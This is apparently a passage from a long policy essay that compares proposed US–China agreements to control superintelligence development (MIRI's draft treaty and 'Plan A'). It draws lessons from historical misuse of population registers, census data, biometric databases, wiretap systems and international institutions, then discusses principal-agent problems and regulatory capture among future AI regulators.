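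A country that blocked an inspection might still face an attack. Each of the two powers would run its own intelligence operations, and any member with "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act alone. That member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger was over. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression.

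Either the United States or China could order a bombing on its own, and the council would review each attack afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, it apparently could not condemn an attack unless the country that ordered it agreed.

MIRI gets around the veto by letting individual states punish violations, which is closer to mutual threats than to Baruch's Authority. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty limit it. That is a reasonable view of the two great powers, which would have such options anyway. Smaller states would fare much worse, because they could be attacked under these rules but could hardly attack the United States or China. Leaving the treaty would not protect them either. A departing state would have to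 give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and other countries could still attack it afterwards if it seemed to be pursuing superintelligence.

### Plan A: each side holds the other's switch

Plan A has no council that could order a shutdown. Each government would regulate its own companies, whose training work would be public. If the agreement broke down, either country could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it.

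Kokotajlo explains how in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One way is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. In case somebody hacks that system, he also suggests a cruder backup in which each country builds its new data centres within the other's reach. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If China tried to seize the American data centres, the staff would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

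The purpose is to return both countries to roughly where they were before the agreement. While AI progressed slowly, the world would keep building chips, so a race that resumed in 2033 would be much faster than one in 2029.

### Can a deal work without a way to settle disputes?

In July 2026 the online essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that Plan A explains in detail how governments could watch and destroy each other's computers, but not how they would decide what to forbid. In one episode of the Plan A story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The general rule is that countries ban whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

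The essay argues that international agreements should limit the issues over which states can bargain and threaten each other, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure does. Without something similar for AI, each serious disagreement could become another Cuban Missile Crisis, so governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy.

The trade example also shows the limits of procedure. In December 2019 the organisation's appeals body could no longer hear cases, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that lost a case could then avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal that no one could hear.

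A member of the AI Futures Project replied below the essay that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had struck the right balance, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The member argued that even if countries had to improvise case by case, public information and the threat of destruction would make the situation better than it is now.

The critic raised two more objections. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows the other can see them. Nobody would have such a clear signal of a dangerous advance in AI. Governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree.

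A government could also use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might disable everyone's chips because America would lose more. Beijing might also fear that an unstable American president would use the switch in a dispute over something else. Kokotajlo partly accepts that this could happen, since he lists a war over Taiwan among the situations in which the new data centres should be destroyed.

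The reply makes a fair case that Plan A would improve on having no agreement, but it does not explain what would happen between a complaint and the use of the switch. The critic concedes that this gap is hard to fill. Two countries cannot outvote each other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

However, a procedure can be useful without producing a verdict. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials met privately to discuss possible violations of the two countries' missile treaties. It cleared up several misunderstandings without ever taking a vote. It was less successful with a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Americans complained about in 1983. The Soviet government didn't admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. Plan A could add a similar commission with deadlines like MIRI's.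 This would help with honest disagreements, but a country determined to cheat could still use the meetings to stall.

Clearer rules would also reduce the need for expert judgement. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed making it illegal for anyone but the international authority to own a dangerous plant, and both AI plans treat large data centres outside the inspection system similarly. The hard cases would arise inside licensed data centres. MIRI's FLOP limits would settle many of these by calculation, while Plan A would leave more of them open to dispute over how capable or dangerous a method is.

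### Would anyone use the switch?

A threat to destroy data centres also has to be believable. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI, examines this problem in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The paper focuses on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress keeps accelerating. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make the explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

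A government might have only days, or even hours, to detect a violation, decide what to do and destroy the data centres. The violator could copy the new model's weights elsewhere before it lost its computers, send troops to defend the buildings, or secretly disable the switches in the chips.

Forethought worries most that the other government would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody launches, but Plan A needs a country to carry out its threat against a violator even though it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. If the United States cheated, China could carry out the threat and accept that loss, or keep its data centres and join the race. A violator with working chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so Plan A would let the rival destroy those too, and using the switch could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

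The balance might also favour one side. Forethought calculates that destroying the data centres in 2040 would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth, because both countries would be left with the chips they had before the deal. The critic of Plan A imagined China gaining from a mutual shutdown. Both could be right, because Forethought counts the remaining chips and the critic considers how much each economy depends on them. But if either country expected to gain an advantage, the threat would no longer deter both equally.

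One remedy Forethought suggests is to program very reliable AI systems to bomb data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would prevent hesitation but make false alarms far more dangerous. Even missile warnings are less clear than the comparison with radar suggests. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Violations of an AI agreement would probably be harder to recognise, so it seems worth still requiring human approval.

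Forethought leans instead towards not building any more data centres or chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. A breakdown would then be less explosive, and governments would have less to destroy. But software is easier to steal than a data centre, so secret projects would benefit more.

### What would other countries accept?

Both plans assume most of the world would follow the two great powers. *Introducing Plan A* describes the other countries that make advanced chips as "client states kept on very short leashes". This seems to underestimate their bargaining power. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so both governments could demand something in return for cooperating.

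Taiwan would be an especially awkward case because Beijing claims the island and Taipei would have good reason to fear Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Other members of MIRI's agreement could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the council could change the treaty without their votes. In return, the coalition might offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States will sometimes accept unequal terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, though it lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and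 built them too. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence, so their agreement would have to work far better than the treaty it is modeled on.

Middle powers have more to gain under Plan A, because companies in several countries could catch up with the leaders. Forethought points out that this would complicate the threats. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could no longer shut down all of Europe's computers by itself, and China and Europe could cheat together.

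Countries that hosted the data centres would also take a risk. The interviewer at 80,000 Hours said that if she were Canadian, she might well protest. Kokotajlo replied that the two powers could choose other hosts. He thinks many countries would welcome the influence, and that a host could ask for money, part-ownership or a way to see what the computers were doing.

Neither of his examples looks like an easy choice. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) promises to strengthen the country's sovereignty "at a time when it is being deeply challenged" and to form alliances with like-minded countries. Mongolia's government has a strategy called "Sovereign by Design" and, according to Inside Mongolia, has signed a memorandum with the chip company Blaize to develop computing at home and rely less on foreign technology. Mongolia still lacks infrastructure,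 so it might well want the investment. But both governments are seeking more control over AI on their own territory, and Plan A would put data centres there so that a foreign power could seize them.

### Where do talks between the United States and China stand?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. As of October 2026 the two governments are still talking, but they have announced no joint limits on training, no inspections of each other's data centres and no mutual off switch. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

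A deal also requires both governments to want one at the same time. The Plan A story assumes that China will agree because it is falling behind. The critic doubts this, putting the American lead at perhaps eight months and noting that China leads in electricity generation, batteries and industrial robots. The AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This is true, but it also means that whichever country is ahead will have less reason to sign.

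Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with domestic American regulation. The government could, for example, require AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thinks research and training may now take about half. He says the rule would slow Chinese developers too, because they copy so many American ideas. Washington would seek the full agreement only if China raced ahead anyway. A domestic rule would not need other countries' agreement, but it would leave Chinese companies free to publish the weights of any models they built.

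## How have well-meant public systems been turned to other uses?

The institutions in these plans would have to last for decades, probably longer than the governments that set them up. Nobody has run anything like them for AI, so the nearest evidence on whether they would keep to their purpose comes from older public systems that track people, phone calls, weapons and money. Most of the people who built those systems had respectable reasons, but some of the systems were later used for very different purposes, including mass murder.

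### The Dutch population register

Dutch towns had kept registers of their residents since 1850, under the same rules everywhere. From 1938 each person had a separate card, and people had to report changes such as a new address. H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistics office, wrote in 1938 that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave". *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a history of how governments have misused population data, reports that he expected it to simplify local government and help social research.

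Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. The occupiers wanted to extract a list of Jews from the town registers. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who supervised the registers, advised against it because the cards showed only who belonged to a Jewish congregation. Nazi rules counted Jewish grandparents, and tracing those would take years. Early in 1941 the occupiers instead ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with their mayor.

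Lentz wrote the instructions and checked the results. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) reconstructs the process from the surviving letters between Lentz and the mayors. Lentz's office sent a list of corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that submitted forms. He rented a machine that counted punched cards, and by October 1941 his staff had recorded 140,001 people whom the Germans classed as full Jews. Lentz also designed the identity card that everyone aged 15 or over had to have, with a photograph, a fingerprint and three watermarks. Cards belonging to Jews carried a large "J". According to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, the police also used the cards to look for resistance fighters and people avoiding forced labour.

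The addresses on the 1941 forms soon went out of date, but the towns kept their own cards current. In 1942 the occupiers made mayors send lists of Jewish residents, with exact addresses, to the office that organised the deportations. Most Jews then received a summons by post, or police came to their homes.

Lentz's totals also exposed people who might otherwise have escaped deportation. In 1941, 18,886 people classed as full Jews reported being married to non-Jews, a group the Germans later exempted. Lentz's office thought the number was too high, so the occupiers made these people declare their marriages again. By late November 1942 only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes thinks thousands more might have qualified for the exemption if nobody had added up the forms.

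*The Holocaust in Dutch Historiography* (Kristel, 2019) records that the Germans murdered 100,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands. That is over 70%, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

Efforts to limit the harm did little or came too late. Very few people refused to register, because many assumed the authorities could find them anyway. Forgers produced false identity cards, though the watermarks made this difficult. In March 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only part of it. British aircraft bombed the building that held the original forms in April 1944, when most of the deportations were over.

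### How much of the death rate was due to the register?

Seltzer and Anderson consider the register critical. They point out that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration.

Tammes tested the idea by comparing 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. Places with less registration tended to have more deaths, though the trend was not statistically significant. At least 80% of Jews died in every place without full registration before the killing, except Denmark and Romania. In the Baltic states and Ukraine, the killing squads often relied on local police and neighbours to point people out. Tammes also compared Dutch towns, which had all registered their Jews in the same way, and found that survival rates varied enormously.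 Zeeland had the highest survival rate of any province, and officials there had started making lists in June 1940, before anyone had issued a regulation.

These results show that the Germans could have carried out the Holocaust without registers, but they are much weaker evidence that the Dutch register made no difference. Eastern Europe differed from the Netherlands in many other ways, and if every Dutch town kept the same register, comparing the towns cannot show what would have happened without one. Tammes himself writes that registration seems to explain part of the high Dutch death rate, because it supplied the addresses.

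In Belgium, registers of Jews seem to have done the most damage where the police were willing to use them. Antwerp and Brussels both compiled registers, but 65% of Antwerp's Jews died, compared with 37% in Brussels. Historians cite the Antwerp police's greater readiness to help with arrests and the earlier registration of foreign Jews there. In Denmark, which had no such register, German soldiers raided the Jewish community's offices for names but found little, because its leaders had moved the records to state archives. After the plan to deport Denmark's Jews leaked, about 7,200 people escaped to Sweden by boat.

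### René Carmille's obstruction in France

Writers often contrast Lentz with René Carmille, the army official who ran France's national statistics service under the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany. Carmille had built a system of punched cards and personal identification numbers, partly to help France secretly prepare to mobilise an army again. Vichy also wanted to identify Jews. According to Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), Carmille stalled the work and set up his machines so that they never recorded the answers about Jewish descent. He belonged to a resistance network. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp in January 1945.

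His record is less clear than this story suggests. Seltzer and Anderson list him among the officials who used the occupation to propose large new collections of data, which exposed vulnerable people to further risk. He may have been an ambitious statistician who later turned to sabotage, or the proposals may have been cover. French police also didn't depend on his machines. In Paris they kept their own register of Jews and updated it constantly. Carmille could obstruct only his own office, so he probably saved fewer people than the legend implies.

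### The American census and the internment of Japanese Americans

The United States counts its population every ten years, originally to share out seats in Congress. A 1929 law restricted the answers to statistical purposes and forbade using them to harm the people who gave them.

Pressure to relax this law began before the country was at war. *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer's 2006 comment on another account of these events, describes a proposal from late 1939 to give the FBI and military intelligence access to individual census records. William Austin, the census director, opposed it, and the government dropped the idea. Austin had to retire in early 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, was working to change the law within days of taking over.

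Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, the Census Bureau released the first of a series of tables on people of Japanese ancestry. It later gave the Army figures for small districts and maps showing how many of them lived on each block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help organise their removal. Capt told him by telegram not to be hampered by "old Bureau habits".

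Kenneth Prewitt, a later census director, points out in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the block figures did not identify anyone. But the Army learned from them where to look. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", statistics for areas so small that officials can use them to find a particular group. They say most people now agree that the bureau broke at least the spirit of the law.

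In March 1942 Congress suspended census confidentiality, as census director J.C. Capt had wanted. In August 1943 the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry around Washington, and the bureau supplied a list of 76 people within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*.

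The government interned about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. A federal commission later found no military necessity and blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Census data made it easier to remove these people, but the Army could probably have removed most of them without it. It is unclear whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the Washington list.

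Austin's resistance and the 1929 law delayed the release of names, and Congress restored confidentiality in 1947. The public learned very little about what happened in between. From the 1960 census onwards, the bureau advertised its supposed refusal to give names to the War Department in 1942 as proof that people could trust it. Okamura disputed this claim before the federal commission in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*. The evidence of the 1943 release became public only in 2007, after researchers found copies of the memos in the Commerce Department's files.

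### Biometric records in Afghanistan

From 2004, foreign governments paid for several large databases of Afghans' fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. The American military built one to identify possible attackers and to check people who worked for it. The Afghan government created another, with the FBI's help, to keep criminals and Taliban members out of the army and police. Others handled salaries or identity cards. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022) describes six systems. The American military's system alone held records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan.

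The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. They gained control of the ministries and captured some American handheld scanners. A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that Taliban fighters detained him for 12 days that November and scanned his irises with one of these devices. They said they would kill him if it showed he had been in the military, but it found no match. Six judges believed the Taliban were using the Supreme Court's payroll to find them. One said Taliban members had looked for her at her mother's address, which only the court's system contained.

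It is hard to tell how much harm the databases did. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks, but did not link those cases to biometric records. Accounts conflict on whether the Taliban had access to the army and police payroll. A United Nations employee said their access was unrestricted, but a former government adviser had heard from technical staff that the ministries lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that the Americans had apparently taken the servers away. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases* reports that the captured scanners gave only limited access because most of the data was on remote servers.

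Journalists reported as early as 2016 that the Taliban were scanning bus passengers and executing those they identified as members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that it is unclear where the data came from.

The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) has more recently reported that the Taliban have used biometrics to find and dismiss former government personnel in their security forces. Some former soldiers could not register a vehicle because the process includes a biometric check that revealed their past service.

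Some Afghans had protected themselves by hiding their occupations when they enrolled, though they could not have hidden their fingerprints. Five of the judges left out their profession when they applied for an identity card, and a senior officer listed himself as a farmer.

### Intruders in the wiretapping system

Telephone companies in many countries must be able to copy a customer's calls for the police when a court approves it. In two major cases, outsiders have gained access to these systems.

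In 2003 the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson updated the exchanges in Vodafone's Greek network. The update included software for copying calls, which was supposed to stay inactive because Vodafone had not bought the program for managing police requests. Around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics, intruders installed software that activated the call-copying function and hid their activity. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several ministers, military officers and activists.

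The eavesdroppers were exposed only because a mistake made their software interfere with text messages in January 2005. Ericsson found the software while looking for the fault. Vodafone removed it at once, which stopped the tapping but also warned the eavesdroppers before the police could trace them. Ten years later, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American intelligence officer. Investigators still have not publicly established everything the eavesdroppers learned or did with it.

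Since 1994 the United States has required phone companies to build wiretap access into their networks. In autumn 2024 press reports and then officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American telecommunications companies, nine by the White House's eventual count. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the companies' information about court-ordered surveillance. That information might show Chinese intelligence which of its agents the FBI was watching.

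Poor security in the companies' networks caused much of this damage, so the wiretapping law is not to blame for all of it. The best protection for users was end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the phone company from reading messages. Federal officials recommended it to the public in December 2024, after the FBI had spent years asking for ways around it.

The Athens case is more worrying for anyone designing an off switch for AI chips. The function was dangerous even though its owner had never used it, and nobody was watching it closely because nobody expected activity there.

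### International systems and their members

In 1991 the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence. When Iraq hid evidence, the inspectors began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how it was doing so, and American agencies took over more and more of the listening.

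In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection operation in Iraq, to spy on the country for its own purposes, including with devices it had hidden in UNSCOM's monitoring equipment. Officials anonymously confirmed parts of the story, but the government maintained that it had been helping the inspectors. Inspection and spying were hard to separate because the units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those units in December 1998, and analysts suspected that information from the inspections had helped choose the targets.

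UNSCOM destroyed large quantities of weapons. But the inspectors who left before the bombing never returned, and Iraq let in no replacements for almost four years. The spying scandal gave Iraq a credible excuse, but it was only part of the reason, because Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the spying became public. The replacement body hired its inspectors as UN employees to make them less dependent on their governments.

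Authoritarian governments have also used some of Interpol's "red notices" to pursue critics and refugees. A police force that wants someone arrested abroad can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate one. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political cases, but for a long time it checked requests lightly. After it introduced an online system, the number of new notices grew from fewer than 2,000 a year in the early 2000s to about 13,000 in 2017.

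In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer whom Australia had accepted as a refugee. Bahrain had obtained an Interpol red notice against him, which broke Interpol's policy on refugees. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand kept him in prison for more than two months while Bahrain sought his extradition. Interpol has since reviewed notices more thoroughly. People can apply to have theirs deleted, but Interpol cannot force a government to release anyone.

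The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards against money laundering and, since 2001, against the financing of terrorism. Its members assess each other, and a bad result can make it harder for a country's banks to do business abroad. One standard required governments to protect charities from terrorists who might use them to move money, and until 2016 it described charities as particularly vulnerable.

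Some governments used this against groups they disliked. In 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the transactions of dozens of journalists and civil society organisations. That December, Turkey passed a law giving its interior ministry more power to inspect organisations and suspend their officials, and presented it as a response to the task force. Amnesty International and others argued that the law went far beyond the standard. The task force had not ordered these measures, but its authority made a repressive law look like an international duty. It has since revised the standard to discourage excessive restrictions.

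### Systems that mostly kept to their purpose

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear facilities for more than sixty years to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It has a much better record than UNSCOM. Its inspectors weigh and measure uranium and plutonium, compare the results with the operator's accounts, and install cameras and seals. A list of fuel rods is of little use to a government that wants to persecute someone. The agency employs its own inspectors, and a country can reject any inspector it distrusts. Inspected countries also sit on the agency's board, so they would resist any attempt to widen the inspections into general spying.

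Because their role was so narrow, inspectors before 1991 checked mainly what governments had declared, which allowed Iraq to run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency then acquired broader powers in countries that agreed to them. In June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. Iran accused the agency of helping its enemies, which the agency denied, and suspended cooperation.

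The network that monitors for nuclear tests has an even better record of reuse. It detects vibrations, underwater sound and radioactive particles, and its data has also supported tsunami warnings and helped scientists follow the radioactive release from Fukushima in 2011.

Governments have often kept population registers to their intended uses too. Denmark, Sweden and other democracies have used them for decades to run elections, taxes and health services. After the Second World War, the Dutch kept their register but removed religion from it.

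### What the failures cannot tell us

The best-known cases drew attention because they went badly, so they cannot show how often such systems fail. Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented cases in which governments misused population data or officials tried to extend it in dangerous ways. Six are connected with the Holocaust, and Seltzer and Anderson warn that even the cases they studied may not be representative. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the censuses and registers that never harmed anyone, and there must be far more of those.

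There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because some systems that look clean may have been misused without the public finding out. It took 64 years for the Census Bureau's list of names to become public, and the Athens tapping might have continued much longer if the intruders had tested their software better.

If a system had a 1% chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance over fifty years would be about 39%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 5%. We cannot tell from history which rate is closer to the truth for a new kind of institution, but history is better evidence of how systems go wrong, and so of what to look for in a plan.

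### A register of people and a register of chips

The same few problems recur in very different places. Some would apply directly to a registry of AI chips and others much less.

| What went wrong | Where it happened | Risk in a chip registry |
|---|---|---|
| A new regime inherited the records | The Netherlands, Afghanistan | Present, but chips go out of date in years, while fingerprints last a lifetime |
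| Officials found a second use for the data | The American census | Present: the registry could guide trade disputes, industrial spying or bombing |
| Outsiders gained access | Athens, Salt Typhoon | High if the system includes a remote off switch |
| Members exploited a shared institution | UNSCOM, Interpol | High if rival powers inspect each other |
| Administrators did more than they had to | Lentz, Capt | Present in any large organisation |
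| The records classified people by religion, ancestry or job | The Netherlands, Rwanda, Afghanistan | Low while the registry covers only data centres |

Rwanda shows how long a classification can remain dangerous. In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials used a population register to fix people's identity as Hutu or Tutsi, categories that had been much looser, so that they could favour the Tutsi. The register still existed after colonial rule ended, and in 1994 the organisers of the genocide used it to help plan the killing of Tutsi.

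A registry of the chips in large data centres would list machines rather than people, and in this respect it would be much closer to nuclear accounting than to the Dutch register. Most of the owners would be companies with lawyers and, in many cases, friends in government. Someone who seized the registry could do serious harm by stealing business secrets or learning which buildings to attack, but a government could not use it as a list of people to arrest.

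The Dutch deportations needed thousands of officials and police officers, and in some places enough of them delayed or refused that lives were saved. An off switch that disabled chips remotely might need only a handful of people. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on AI, whoever controlled the switch could threaten a whole country. The switch would also be a more valuable target for intruders than any telephone exchange.

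The plans would create some records about people too. Chipmakers and cloud companies would have to identify their customers, and inspectors who repeated a data centre's work might handle users' private messages. Under MIRI's agreement, governments would also interview scientists to enforce a ban on research. A list of the scientists' names, employers and specialities could help a government recruit them, threaten them or keep them from leaving the country. Like the Afghan payrolls, it would classify people by occupation.

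The comparison would change most if governments extended the registry to home computers, which neither plan proposes. To enforce a ban on private use, an authority would need an up-to-date record of who owned each powerful graphics card and where they lived.

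## Why might the people running the system misuse it?

Whether a list of people who own powerful graphics cards is used against them depends on the officials who keep it and on whoever gives those officials orders. Economists call the difficulty of relying on others to act for you a principal-agent problem. For example, a homeowner (the principal) hires a builder (the agent) who knows more about the work and has his own aims, and the homeowner cannot watch everything he does.

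The usual remedy is to pay officials for results, but that would work badly for an authority that prevents catastrophes. Suppose its controls cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. A year without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome with or without the controls, so nobody could tell from the results whether the officials had done their job.

### Whose aims should the operators serve?

"Aligning" the operators of a control system means getting them to pursue the right aims even when nobody is checking. Someone first has to decide whose aims those are. They could be the aims of humanity as a whole, of the states in the agreement, or of the founders who wrote its charter.

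Officials running the system might be loyal to humanity, to the leading member states or to the founders' text, and these loyalties can conflict. Suppose an authority has banned large training runs for fifteen years, and researchers then find what looks like a safe way to build superintelligence. Most of humanity might gain from lifting the ban, but the leading member states might prefer to keep it because their own companies hold the only licences. The founders wrote that the ban should last until superintelligence is safe, and an official loyal to their text could keep waiting for a proof that no research can supply.

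Each candidate also has a weakness as a principal. Humanity as a whole cannot issue instructions, and people disagree about most things. Member states can issue instructions, but many governments do not answer to voters, and the most powerful could agree to serve themselves at everyone else's expense. A charter does not cover questions its drafters never considered. The head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, whom the United States forced out, was disobedient if he worked for the member states but loyal if he worked for the purpose of the treaty.

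The most defensible view is that the authority should serve humanity, and that governments also act on humanity's behalf. On this view, misuse includes any use of the system against the people it is meant to protect, even if every member state approves.

### Selection: who wants the job?

Some people want power for its own sake, and they will try harder than others to get a post that offers a lot of it. Others may join for material gain. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) that many people joined totalitarian parties for the economic benefits of membership. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government that needs ruthless acts will end up promoting people willing to commit them, because the others refuse or leave. Even people who are sincere at the start may later misuse the system.

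Experiments suggest that government jobs can attract either dishonest or honest people. In India, Hanna and Wang (2017) had students roll dice in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Those who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Danish researchers found the opposite in a similar game, perhaps because the Danish civil service has a reputation for honesty and offers few chances to steal. If so, the design of a job affects who wants it. Few people who want to dominate others would apply to count chips in a data centre, but some might apply for a job that let them switch off another country's economy.

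### Incentives on the job

Honest officials can drift into misuse as well. Everyone will blame an inspector who approves a training run that ends in disaster, but hardly anyone outside the companies will notice if the inspector forbids a thousand harmless ones. Under that pressure, a conscientious person will keep asking for more data and wider powers.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that have helped governments control people under several kinds of regime. Officials in both democracies and dictatorships have pooled data from many sources, merged civilian with military systems, relied too much on automation and left gaps in oversight. The AI does not have to be advanced or even accurate to help governments do this. An authority founded by democracies could therefore build a repressive system through a series of ordinary technical decisions.

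Caplan writes that leaders of totalitarian movements gradually cared less about their original goals and more about staying in control. Their subordinates stopped passing on bad news because warning of a disaster sounded like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A safety authority that changed in the same way would become more oppressive and worse at preventing catastrophes.

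### Capture by the companies it regulates

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, though the phrase does not appear in Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in an essay on its influence.

Stigler argued that a powerful industry may want rules rather than cash because new companies would enter the business to share the cash, whereas a licensing rule keeps them out. By his account, the American airline regulator had not let any new long-distance carrier start since its creation in 1938. Industries also use regulation against substitutes. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed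 with the trains.

Both motives would exist in AI. Licences for large data centres would protect the companies that already had them, and a ban on new open-weight models would remove a free substitute for the hosted models those companies sell. The companies could influence the authority without bribing inspectors, because it would have to hire people who understand training runs, and many of them would have worked for the companies or hope to do so later.

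Even a worthwhile rule can have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises another economist's examples of tests for new medicines and the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, both of which impose costs that large firms can bear more easily than small ones.

Stigler went too far in calling this the general rule, as ProMarket says in an otherwise admiring essay. He admitted that small firms often gain political influence out of proportion to their size. When the government shared out rights to import oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%. Capture can also end, as it did when Congress opened airlines to competition in 1978.

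He also noted that some industries gain little from regulation because they cannot control substitutes for what they sell. Bus companies, for example, could not stop people from sharing cars. AI companies would be in a similar position if people ran models on home computers, and would have a commercial reason to support controls on private hardware.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs, in *Government Growth*, describes a "ratchet effect", in which governments expand in a crisis and shrink only part of the way back afterwards. American government spending rose from 7.5% of national output in 1913 to 12.1% in 1920, after the First World War, and British spending rose from 12.7% to 26.2%. Wartime powers survive in statutes and court rulings, and people get used to them. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

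In Higgs's theory, as the Mercatus Center explains, a crisis makes government grow permanently only if the prevailing ideology allows it, and public attitudes can also hold a government back.

Emergencies carry a risk for democracy too. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75%. Emergency powers probably don't cause all of this increase, because a democracy already in trouble is more likely to declare an emergency, as the 2019 version acknowledges. Governments also declare emergencies when the law doesn't allow it. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* classes 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, and autocratic governments broke the rules more often.

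An AI emergency might be unusually hard to end. A war ends when one side surrenders, but people will still know how to build a dangerous model. MIRI's draft limits the director-general's emergency measures to 30 days, but the danger the agreement addresses could last for decades, and officials could truthfully say every year that it had not passed.

### A worse successor

The founders of an institution do not choose who will run it in thirty years. In the Plan A story, Americans would elect a president three times between when the agreement is signed and when superintelligence arrives, and any of the winners might have very different ideas from the founders about what the system is for.

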